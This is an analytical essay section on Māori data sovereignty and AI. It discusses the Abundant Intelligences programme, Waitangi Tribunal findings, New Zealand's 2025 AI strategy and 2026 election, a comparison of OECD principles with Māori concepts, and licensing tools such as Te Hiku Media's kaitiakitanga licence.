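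Some parts of Indigenous cultures can be written as code. Ātea's programmers turned kinship into access rights, and Sapignoli and Hudson describe how the Palawa scholar Angie Abdilla and her team in Australia wrote Aboriginal protocols as rules in code. But Ātea's programmers formalised only the rules about who may see the knowledge, and left the knowledge itself as people had recorded it.

A community that formalises its knowledge by hand will probably lose detail. Machine learning offers an alternative, because a model can pick up patterns from recordings without anyone writing the concepts down. But it needs many recordings, and it is difficult to trace an answer back to the person it came from. Wiremu Doherty, one of the three professors who explained tikanga to the Law Commission, complained about this at a panel in November 2024. In Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi's *Integrating AI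 with indigenous knowledge*, he accepts that AI gives people instant access to knowledge, but sees in it "no regard for time and provenance".

Herangi objects more directly. In the Junctures conversation, Tawhiao asks her about a hypothetical closed model, hosted in New Zealand under New Zealand law, that could organise a scholar's manuscripts or the minutes of the Māori Land Court, including genealogies. She rejects the idea. Her ancestors memorised genealogies that could take a month to recite, so she considers the machine obsolete. She accepts that not everyone has such a memory and that AI could open the material to more people, but she asks "Do they deserve that knowledge?" and questions what they would do with it.

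Tawhiao had already offered the safeguards that most writers on data sovereignty want, and Herangi still refused. The refusal bears directly on the New Zealand group's plan to bring whakapapa to data. Tawhiao describes herself as an urban Māori trying to recover what her people lost when they moved to the cities. She thinks AI might help with language and genealogy, although it worries her.

Lewis and colleagues say their most significant risk is that joining Indigenous knowledge and computing may prove too hard, or may not change AI in the way they hope. They say it would still be worth discovering where the limits are. That is a reasonable view for researchers, but a community that had shared its knowledge could lose more than they would if the experiment failed. The programme therefore plans agreements under which communities keep the rights to their knowledge, benefit directly from its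 use and share in executive decisions about it. Lewis and colleagues also expect trouble with Western intellectual property law and with keeping so many peoples and disciplines working together.

### Whether AI is still socially incompetent

The paper describes AI systems as "incompetent, even dangerous" when they deal with the variety of human social life. It cites research from 2017 to 2019 on topics such as biased word statistics, risk scores for offenders and government algorithms. Chatbots in 2026 can hold a long, tactful conversation about a death in the family, so "incompetent" no longer describes them well if it means unable to handle feelings or manners.

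Existing AI models can also do more in Māori settings than the paper implies. At the 2025 national festival of Māori performing arts, the group Angitū performed a haka about AI and its dangers. Its leader, Pere Wihongi, said they composed part of it with ChatGPT and then refined it themselves. Te Taka Keegan, who helped lead Ātea's digital library, tested how well existing models answer questions in Māori. Sapignoli and Hudson report that he found ways to get more accurate and culturally appropriate answers by changing the prompts and adding tools. If such changes are enough for many purposes, AI's foundations may be less of an obstacle than Lewis and colleagues suppose.

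Yet some social failures have little to do with skill in conversation. In 2015 Tawhiao recorded a speech by an influential Māori visitor to a university. The speaker recited a genealogy to show shared descent with the audience, and afterwards came over to make sure she deleted that part. The recital was meant for those listeners on that day. A current model could transcribe the recording, explain it and answer a stranger's questions about it, but doing this better would make the breach worse. The relational account of intelligence is most persuasive here, because the failure would depend on who was asking and who had given permission, which no test of the model on its own would show.

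### Why build AI and not refuse it

Lewis told The Eastern Door that "AI is going to happen" and that ignoring it would be very bad for Indigenous people. He would rather fight for a place at the table, or better, "create our own table". The paper adds that people who stay out leave power with those who already have it. It acknowledges critics who want less computing altogether, and maintains that they and the programme share the goal of fair and sustainable systems.

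Lewis may well be right about AI in general, but that does not mean every community should build it, or build it for every purpose. The council at Bluff could have refused the scan, and Herangi would keep genealogies away from AI while others use it for something else. Sapignoli and Hudson include outright rejection among the choices open to Indigenous communities. Whaanga evidently takes the question seriously too. In November 2024 he chaired a panel called "What is AI and should we use it?" before about 90 people at Waipapa marae.

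Lewis and colleagues mention AI's energy use as one reason others refuse it, but do not estimate how much energy their own systems would use. Keolu Fox, a geneticist on the team, has worked with others on a proposal for a network of small data centres on tribal land in the United States, running on renewable power.

Cost is a further difficulty. Whaanga also worked on Tikanga in Technology, a project at Waikato that Maui Hudson led from 2020 to 2025. It aimed to decolonise AI, but its members adapted existing technology because they could not develop entirely new models. Keegan judged that a wholly Māori generative model would cost too much, and recommended giving existing models controlled access to collections that Māori hold. Sapignoli and Hudson warn that Indigenous AI could win recognition in this way while leaving the dominant systems much as they are. Hudson was reporting on his own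 project, which makes the admission more credible.

### What the programme has produced

The Eastern Door reports that the programme's main Canadian grant is almost $23 million. Whaanga and colleagues give the figure as 26 million, possibly in New Zealand dollars. They also list a second Canadian grant of 3 million, and $1 million over three years from the New Zealand government. The programme's 48 researchers include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning.

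The project spent much of its first year on hiring, agreements and policies, which Lewis called "putting the plumbing in place". In November 2024 about 60 members spent ten days travelling from Waitangi in the north of New Zealand to Bluff in the south, meeting tribes and students on the way. Earlier that year Tiriana Anderson, who works with Whaanga, had spoken about AI at six poukai, the regular gatherings of the Māori King movement, five of which drew more than 500 people.

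There is much less technology to report. Sapignoli and Hudson, writing in July 2026, class the programme as speculative work, illustrate it with the 2024 gathering, and describe no prototype. *Abundant Intelligences Aotearoa*, an undated page from the partner institution Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi, lists a single activity, the panel day at which Doherty spoke. This roughly fits the schedule. According to Abundant Intelligences, the funding runs from March 2023 to February 2029, and technical work becomes the main focus only in the last two years. Until then, nobody can tell whether the programme's idea of intelligence will lead to a different kind of machine.

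Few others have tried. *Indigenous peoples and artificial intelligence* (Perera, Vidanaarachchi and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews articles published from 2012 to January 2023 and sorts them into four overlapping groups. Two cover ways AI can help promote Indigenous knowledge, and a third covers the harm AI can do to Indigenous peoples. The fourth, to which Whaanga's paper would belong, covers how Indigenous knowledge could improve AI. According to Sapignoli and Hudson, the review found 53 publications, six of them led by Indigenous researchers. Its coverage ends about two months after the release of ChatGPT, so it leaves out almost all the work on generative AI.

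## 2025 to 2026: the Treaty, New Zealand policy and mainstream AI principles

Māori who want a say over AI can point to a promise the British Crown made in 1840. More than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, nearly all on a Māori text, Te Tiriti o Waitangi, which differs from the English. In the English text, the chiefs give up sovereignty and keep possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and "other properties". In the Māori text, they give up kāwanatanga (governorship), and the Queen promises them tino rangatiratanga (full chiefly authority) over their lands, villages and all their taonga (the things they treasure).

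Many Māori scholars count both knowledge and data among those treasures. In *Reframing Data as a Taonga*, for instance, Hauiti Hakopa bases Māori authority over both on the Treaty's second article, which concerns taonga. The step from knowledge to data is the weaker part of the argument. A family treasures a recording of its grandmother's chant, but the record of a Māori driver's parking fine is also data, and few people would treasure that. The tests in the 2017 chapter on big data, which Whaanga co-wrote, would probably exclude the parking fine.

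Whaanga's argument does not depend on the Treaty. His 2020 essay starts from colonisation around the world, and the 2024 paper starts from theories of knowledge. The Treaty argument about data comes from other Māori scholars and from people who have taken claims to the Waitangi Tribunal, the standing commission that investigates whether the Crown has broken the Treaty.

### What the Tribunal found

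Six people lodged the claim known as Wai 262 on behalf of their tribes in 1991, and the Tribunal reported on it in 2011. It found that New Zealand's intellectual property law did not protect the relationship between Māori and their knowledge. It proposed that anyone who wants to make money from a taonga work, or from Māori knowledge, should first consult its kaitiaki (guardians) and in some cases get their consent. A new commission would settle disputes. The Tribunal proposed weaker rules for works that only look Māori, since they have no particular guardians. On that reasoning, using an image generator to make vaguely Māori spirals would require less permission than using one to copy a tribe's carving of an ancestor.

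The other important inquiry, Wai 2522, concerned a Pacific trade agreement, the CPTPP. The agreement's chapter on electronic commerce limits a government's power to require companies to keep data in the country or disclose their source code. In 2021 the Tribunal found that the Crown had breached the Treaty, because these rules put Māori knowledge at risk and the agreement's exceptions did not protect it well enough. These limits matter for AI because a tribe might want its recordings to stay in New Zealand, or want someone to inspect an algorithm that makes decisions about its members.

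In most cases the Tribunal can only recommend, and the government can decline. Some of the disagreement shows in official definitions of Māori data. Karaitiana Taiuru's (2025) slides, *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance*, credit the Tribunal's trade report with a definition under which Māori data "is a Taonga and subject to Māori Governance". (The slides misnumber the inquiry as Wai 2252.) The government's guidance for businesses, data.govt.nz's *Māori Data and AI*, has almost the same definition but qualifies it with "For many Māori". The qualifier matters because the Crown has a Treaty duty to protect taonga, and saying only that many Māori consider data taonga gives businesses a reason to be polite without establishing that duty.

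A common objection is that the law should treat every citizen alike. David Seymour, leader of the ACT party, introduced a bill to redefine the Treaty's principles, partly in terms of equal rights. Every other party opposed it, and it failed by 112 votes to 11 in April 2025. But the objection has some support in the Treaty, whose third article gives Māori the rights of British subjects.

The objection is strongest against a rule that gives people extra rights purely because of ancestry. Claims like Hakopa's are different because they concern authority that particular groups already had and that the Crown agreed to respect. People don't consider it special treatment when a company controls its own archive, and a hapū often lacks that control only because an outsider made the recordings. This reply is less convincing for a claim over all data about people of Māori descent, since some of them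 don't want a tribe to speak for them.

### The 2025 strategy and the reasons for it

In July 2025 New Zealand became the last OECD country to publish a national AI strategy. *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (MBIE, 2025), from the business ministry, mainly aims to get companies to use AI. MBIE argues that building a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that New Zealand does better to adapt models built by others. It is also concerned that firms are slow to adopt AI. In one survey, 68% of small and medium businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, while in Australia 38% were not planning to adopt it.

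The ministry defends "light-touch" regulation by arguing that uncertainty about future rules puts businesses off, and that existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights already cover AI and can be amended when problems arise. Shane Reti, then the minister for science, gave further reasons in *Going for Growth* (Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), the paper that took the strategy to Cabinet. He believed businesses were best placed to decide how to use AI, and wanted rules no more restrictive than those of comparable OECD countries. He also wanted the government to take a public position to help New Zealand's standing in overseas rankings and attract foreign capital.

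These are respectable reasons for a small country that buys most of its technology abroad, but the assumption that existing law is adequate is questionable. In a comment in the same Cabinet paper, the Privacy Commissioner agreed that New Zealand did not yet need a specific AI law, but wrote that there were "known regulatory gaps" and that he had seen no work on where current rules fail. He also noted that four in five New Zealanders thought the regulation of AI was inadequate.

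Neither the strategy nor the Cabinet paper mentions the Treaty. Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, complained that the strategy omits it in the Science Media Centre's *NZ's first national AI strategy released*, a collection of expert reactions. Taiuru makes the same point in his slides and adds that the strategy refers to the OECD's principles for AI but leaves out those of Māori data sovereignty, the claim that Māori should govern data from or about them. He is right that it adopts no such principles, though MBIE does name "loss of data sovereignty" as a risk in a half-page case study on cultural intellectual property. The case study describes Māori knowledge and data as "both considered taonga" and reports that Te Puni Kōkiri, the Māori development ministry, "is exploring ways" to prevent commercial misuse, fourteen years after the Tribunal proposed a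 way to do so.

Taiuru was much less critical of the government when the Science Media Centre asked him. He counted "tens of references" to Māori matters across the strategy documents and called them a "fair and representative consideration of Māori with AI". He also noted that Māori rights exist in other laws whether or not a strategy repeats them, and his slides list five recent statutes on data and public services that refer to the Treaty. This defence of the government is fair in theory, but most of those statutes concern public bodies or particular industries, while the strategy is for private business in general.

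The slides also show that a reference to the Treaty can have little practical effect. Taiuru sent official information requests to 39 public bodies. Sixteen had no definition of Māori data. Twenty-eight had allocated no staff time to it, while nine had allocated the equivalent of 47.5 full-time staff in total.

### Safeguards, frameworks and an election

Three months after the strategy, the iwi leaders' data group Te Kāhui Raraunga published its own safeguards. According to RNZ, the group wants agencies to check their systems regularly for bias and to be able to abandon a system that proves prejudiced. It also wants an independent monitor, a public register of the algorithms that agencies use, and a rewrite of the Algorithm Charter, under which agencies promise to use algorithms fairly and openly. Kirikowhai Mikaere, the group's lead technician, was concerned that people had provided data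 without giving permission for its use in AI. Maui Hudson, Whaanga and their colleagues had worried about this kind of secondary use in 2017.

Very little of this is specific to Māori. Any patient, for example, would benefit from knowing which algorithm a hospital uses. The group's chair, Rāhui Papa, added the distinctively Māori point that ethical AI begins with honouring the Treaty and putting Māori into its leadership.

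Taiuru's March 2026 framework, *He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi* (roughly "a person, a puppet, a shadow"), is more for communities than for the state. It helps a tribe or organisation judge whether an AI system fits its tikanga and leaves the group in charge of its own knowledge. Waatea News's AI-generated article about the framework does not explain how the assessment works, so it is hard to judge whether two communities using it would reach comparable answers.

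Political parties took up AI during the 2026 election campaign. In September, Labour's *AI in New Zealand's Interests Action Plan* (2026) promised an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and a scheme for creators to control and earn from AI's use of their work. Labour would also put iwi representatives on an expert panel and develop its approach to Māori data ownership and use with iwi and hapū. That goes further than the 2025 strategy, but the plan does not mention the Treaty either, or set out what happens if the government and a hapū disagree. According to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026), the governing National Party stood by its strategy and did not want a separate AI office.

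Labour will not be able to carry out its plan as the leading party of government. The governing coalition won 65 of 130 seats in the final count on 27 November, and MacManus (2026) calculates in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* that the left cannot form a government even with Opportunity, a small party with seven seats. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon needs Opportunity's support to stay in power, according to Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). The light-touch approach therefore looks likely to survive unless Opportunity asks for a different one.

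### The OECD principles and the Māori concepts

The strategy takes its ethics from the OECD. MBIE lists five values: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency; security and safety; and accountability. Whaanga complained in 2020 that codes like this contained little about Indigenous rights.

| Question | OECD principles | Māori concepts |
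|---|---|---|
| Who holds rights? | Mostly individuals, including workers | Individuals, but also whānau, hapū and iwi |
| Who consents? | No separate rule; privacy law mostly covers this | The kaitiaki, on behalf of everyone with a connection |
| What do they protect? | People's freedom, dignity, privacy and equal treatment | Those people, and also the mana and tapu of the material |
| Who decides? | Whoever builds or runs the system, within national law | The people with mana over the material |

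The comparison is slightly unfair to the OECD, which wanted a text short and general enough for dozens of governments to sign. Its principles also leave governments free to do more for Indigenous peoples. But the version Taiuru quotes refers only to the "autonomy of individuals", not to the autonomy of groups.

An invented case shows the difference this makes. A firm in Auckland wants to train a speech model on 300 hours of recordings of elders from one hapū, all of whom have died. A radio station made the recordings in the 1970s, and the company that bought the station will sell access. The firm plans to sell automatic captions first, and later a synthetic voice that reads Māori aloud.

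A conscientious manager following the OECD principles would disclose where the recordings came from, test whether the captions work for speakers of different dialects, secure the files and put someone in charge of complaints. A privacy check would raise few concerns, because New Zealand's Privacy Act does not count a dead person as an individual. Copyright in a recording normally belongs to whoever arranged for it to be made, here the station and its buyer. The manager might phone the families because the principles mention "dignity", but nothing would oblige the firm to accept their answer.

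Someone who starts from the Māori concepts would look for the descendants before listening to the tapes. Whakapapa identifies who is connected to the elders, and those people would have to work out who has the mana to speak for them. They might find genealogies or chants on the tapes that are tapu. They could agree to captions, refuse the synthetic voice and withhold some tapes. They might also do as the council at Bluff did with Ātea and release ten hours first to see how the firm behaves.

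The two approaches agree on a good deal. The descendants would also want accurate captions, secure files and a person to complain to, and the OECD's "inclusive growth" principle gives the firm a reason to share some of the benefits. The government's own voluntary guidance is closer to the descendants' position than the strategy is. On data.govt.nz, the government advises businesses that many Māori see data as also belonging to their whānau, hapū and iwi, and that businesses should avoid training AI on Māori data "without explicit permissions". The main disagreement arises when the hapū refuses, because only the Māori approach treats its refusal as final.

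A refusal also has to come before a firm trains a model, because deleting the tapes afterwards does not remove what the model learned from them.

The firm might object that tikanga differs from place to place. The Spinoff counts more than 100 iwi, each with its own dialect and knowledge systems, and according to data.govt.nz "there is not one list" of guiding values. Experts also disagree. A policy in Taiuru's slides would keep photographs of the dead, genealogies, songs and speeches away from generative AI entirely, whereas Pou Temara imagined his grandchildren talking with his avatar.

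The objection is easy to answer in this case because the firm needs to know the tikanga of only one hapū and can ask. The objection is much stronger when the recordings come from sixty hapū, or from the whole internet. In *The five tests*, Munn suggests a partial solution, which is to apply to AI a method from Hirini Moko Mead, who also explained tikanga to the Supreme Court. Mead's method considers whether an act breaches tapu, what it does to the life force of the thing concerned, whether the parties can put right any wrong, what precedents there are, and which principles apply. Sixty hapū could use the same questions and still give different answers. The firm would then have to leave some recordings out, which is expensive but possible.

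### Turning a value into terms

Another objection to values like kaitiakitanga, that nobody can enforce them, also applies to the OECD's values. Both need someone to turn them into rules, because "fairness" is no more precise than kaitiakitanga. MBIE states that adopting the OECD principles requires no "additional regulatory overlay beyond existing law".

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north, did this with a licence. To transcribe decades of recordings of native speakers, it built a speech recognition model, partly from phrases that volunteers read aloud. MBIE's strategy praises the model, which transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy, but does not mention Te Hiku's terms for sharing its work. Under its kaitiakitanga licence, Te Hiku is the guardian of the data rather than their owner. Outsiders need its permission to use the data, and the benefits should go back to the people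 the data came from.

A company that accepts such terms and breaks them can be sued under ordinary law, and the judge does not need to be an expert in tikanga. The requirement to ask permission is fairly easy to enforce, because the company either has permission or does not. A requirement to benefit Māori is much vaguer, so a careful lawyer would replace it with a share of the income or free use of the software. A licence for the elders' tapes could allow captions, forbid synthetic voices and stop the firm from passing the recordings on.

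But a licence mainly binds those who accept it. It does little against a foreign company that copies recordings from a website without asking, especially if nobody can tell what went into its model. It also depends on having something to license, and in the invented case the hapū does not hold the tapes, so the station's buyer could sell them on its own terms. Labour's copyright scheme might not help either, since the payment could go to the buyer.

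Institutions that hold such material can set their own rules for it. The national museum, Te Papa (2025), drafted an AI policy that recognises Māori data governance as part of the museum's existing duties towards taonga. ARANZ, the archivists' association, has advertised a workshop on labelling data as tapu, noa (unrestricted) or under rāhui (a temporary ban). Such labels show users how the data may be used, but they don't prevent misuse.

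Tribes are better protected when they hold their own data, but most do not. In his slides, Taiuru warns about servers and code, "If we don't own it, we don't control it." He checked 85 tribal web domains and found that 62 iwi kept both their email and their websites, including membership databases, overseas. Only six had both in New Zealand. Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* that the technologist Amber Craig and others at Papawai Marae in Wairarapa are discussing how to bring back data about their land and water and store it on their own land.
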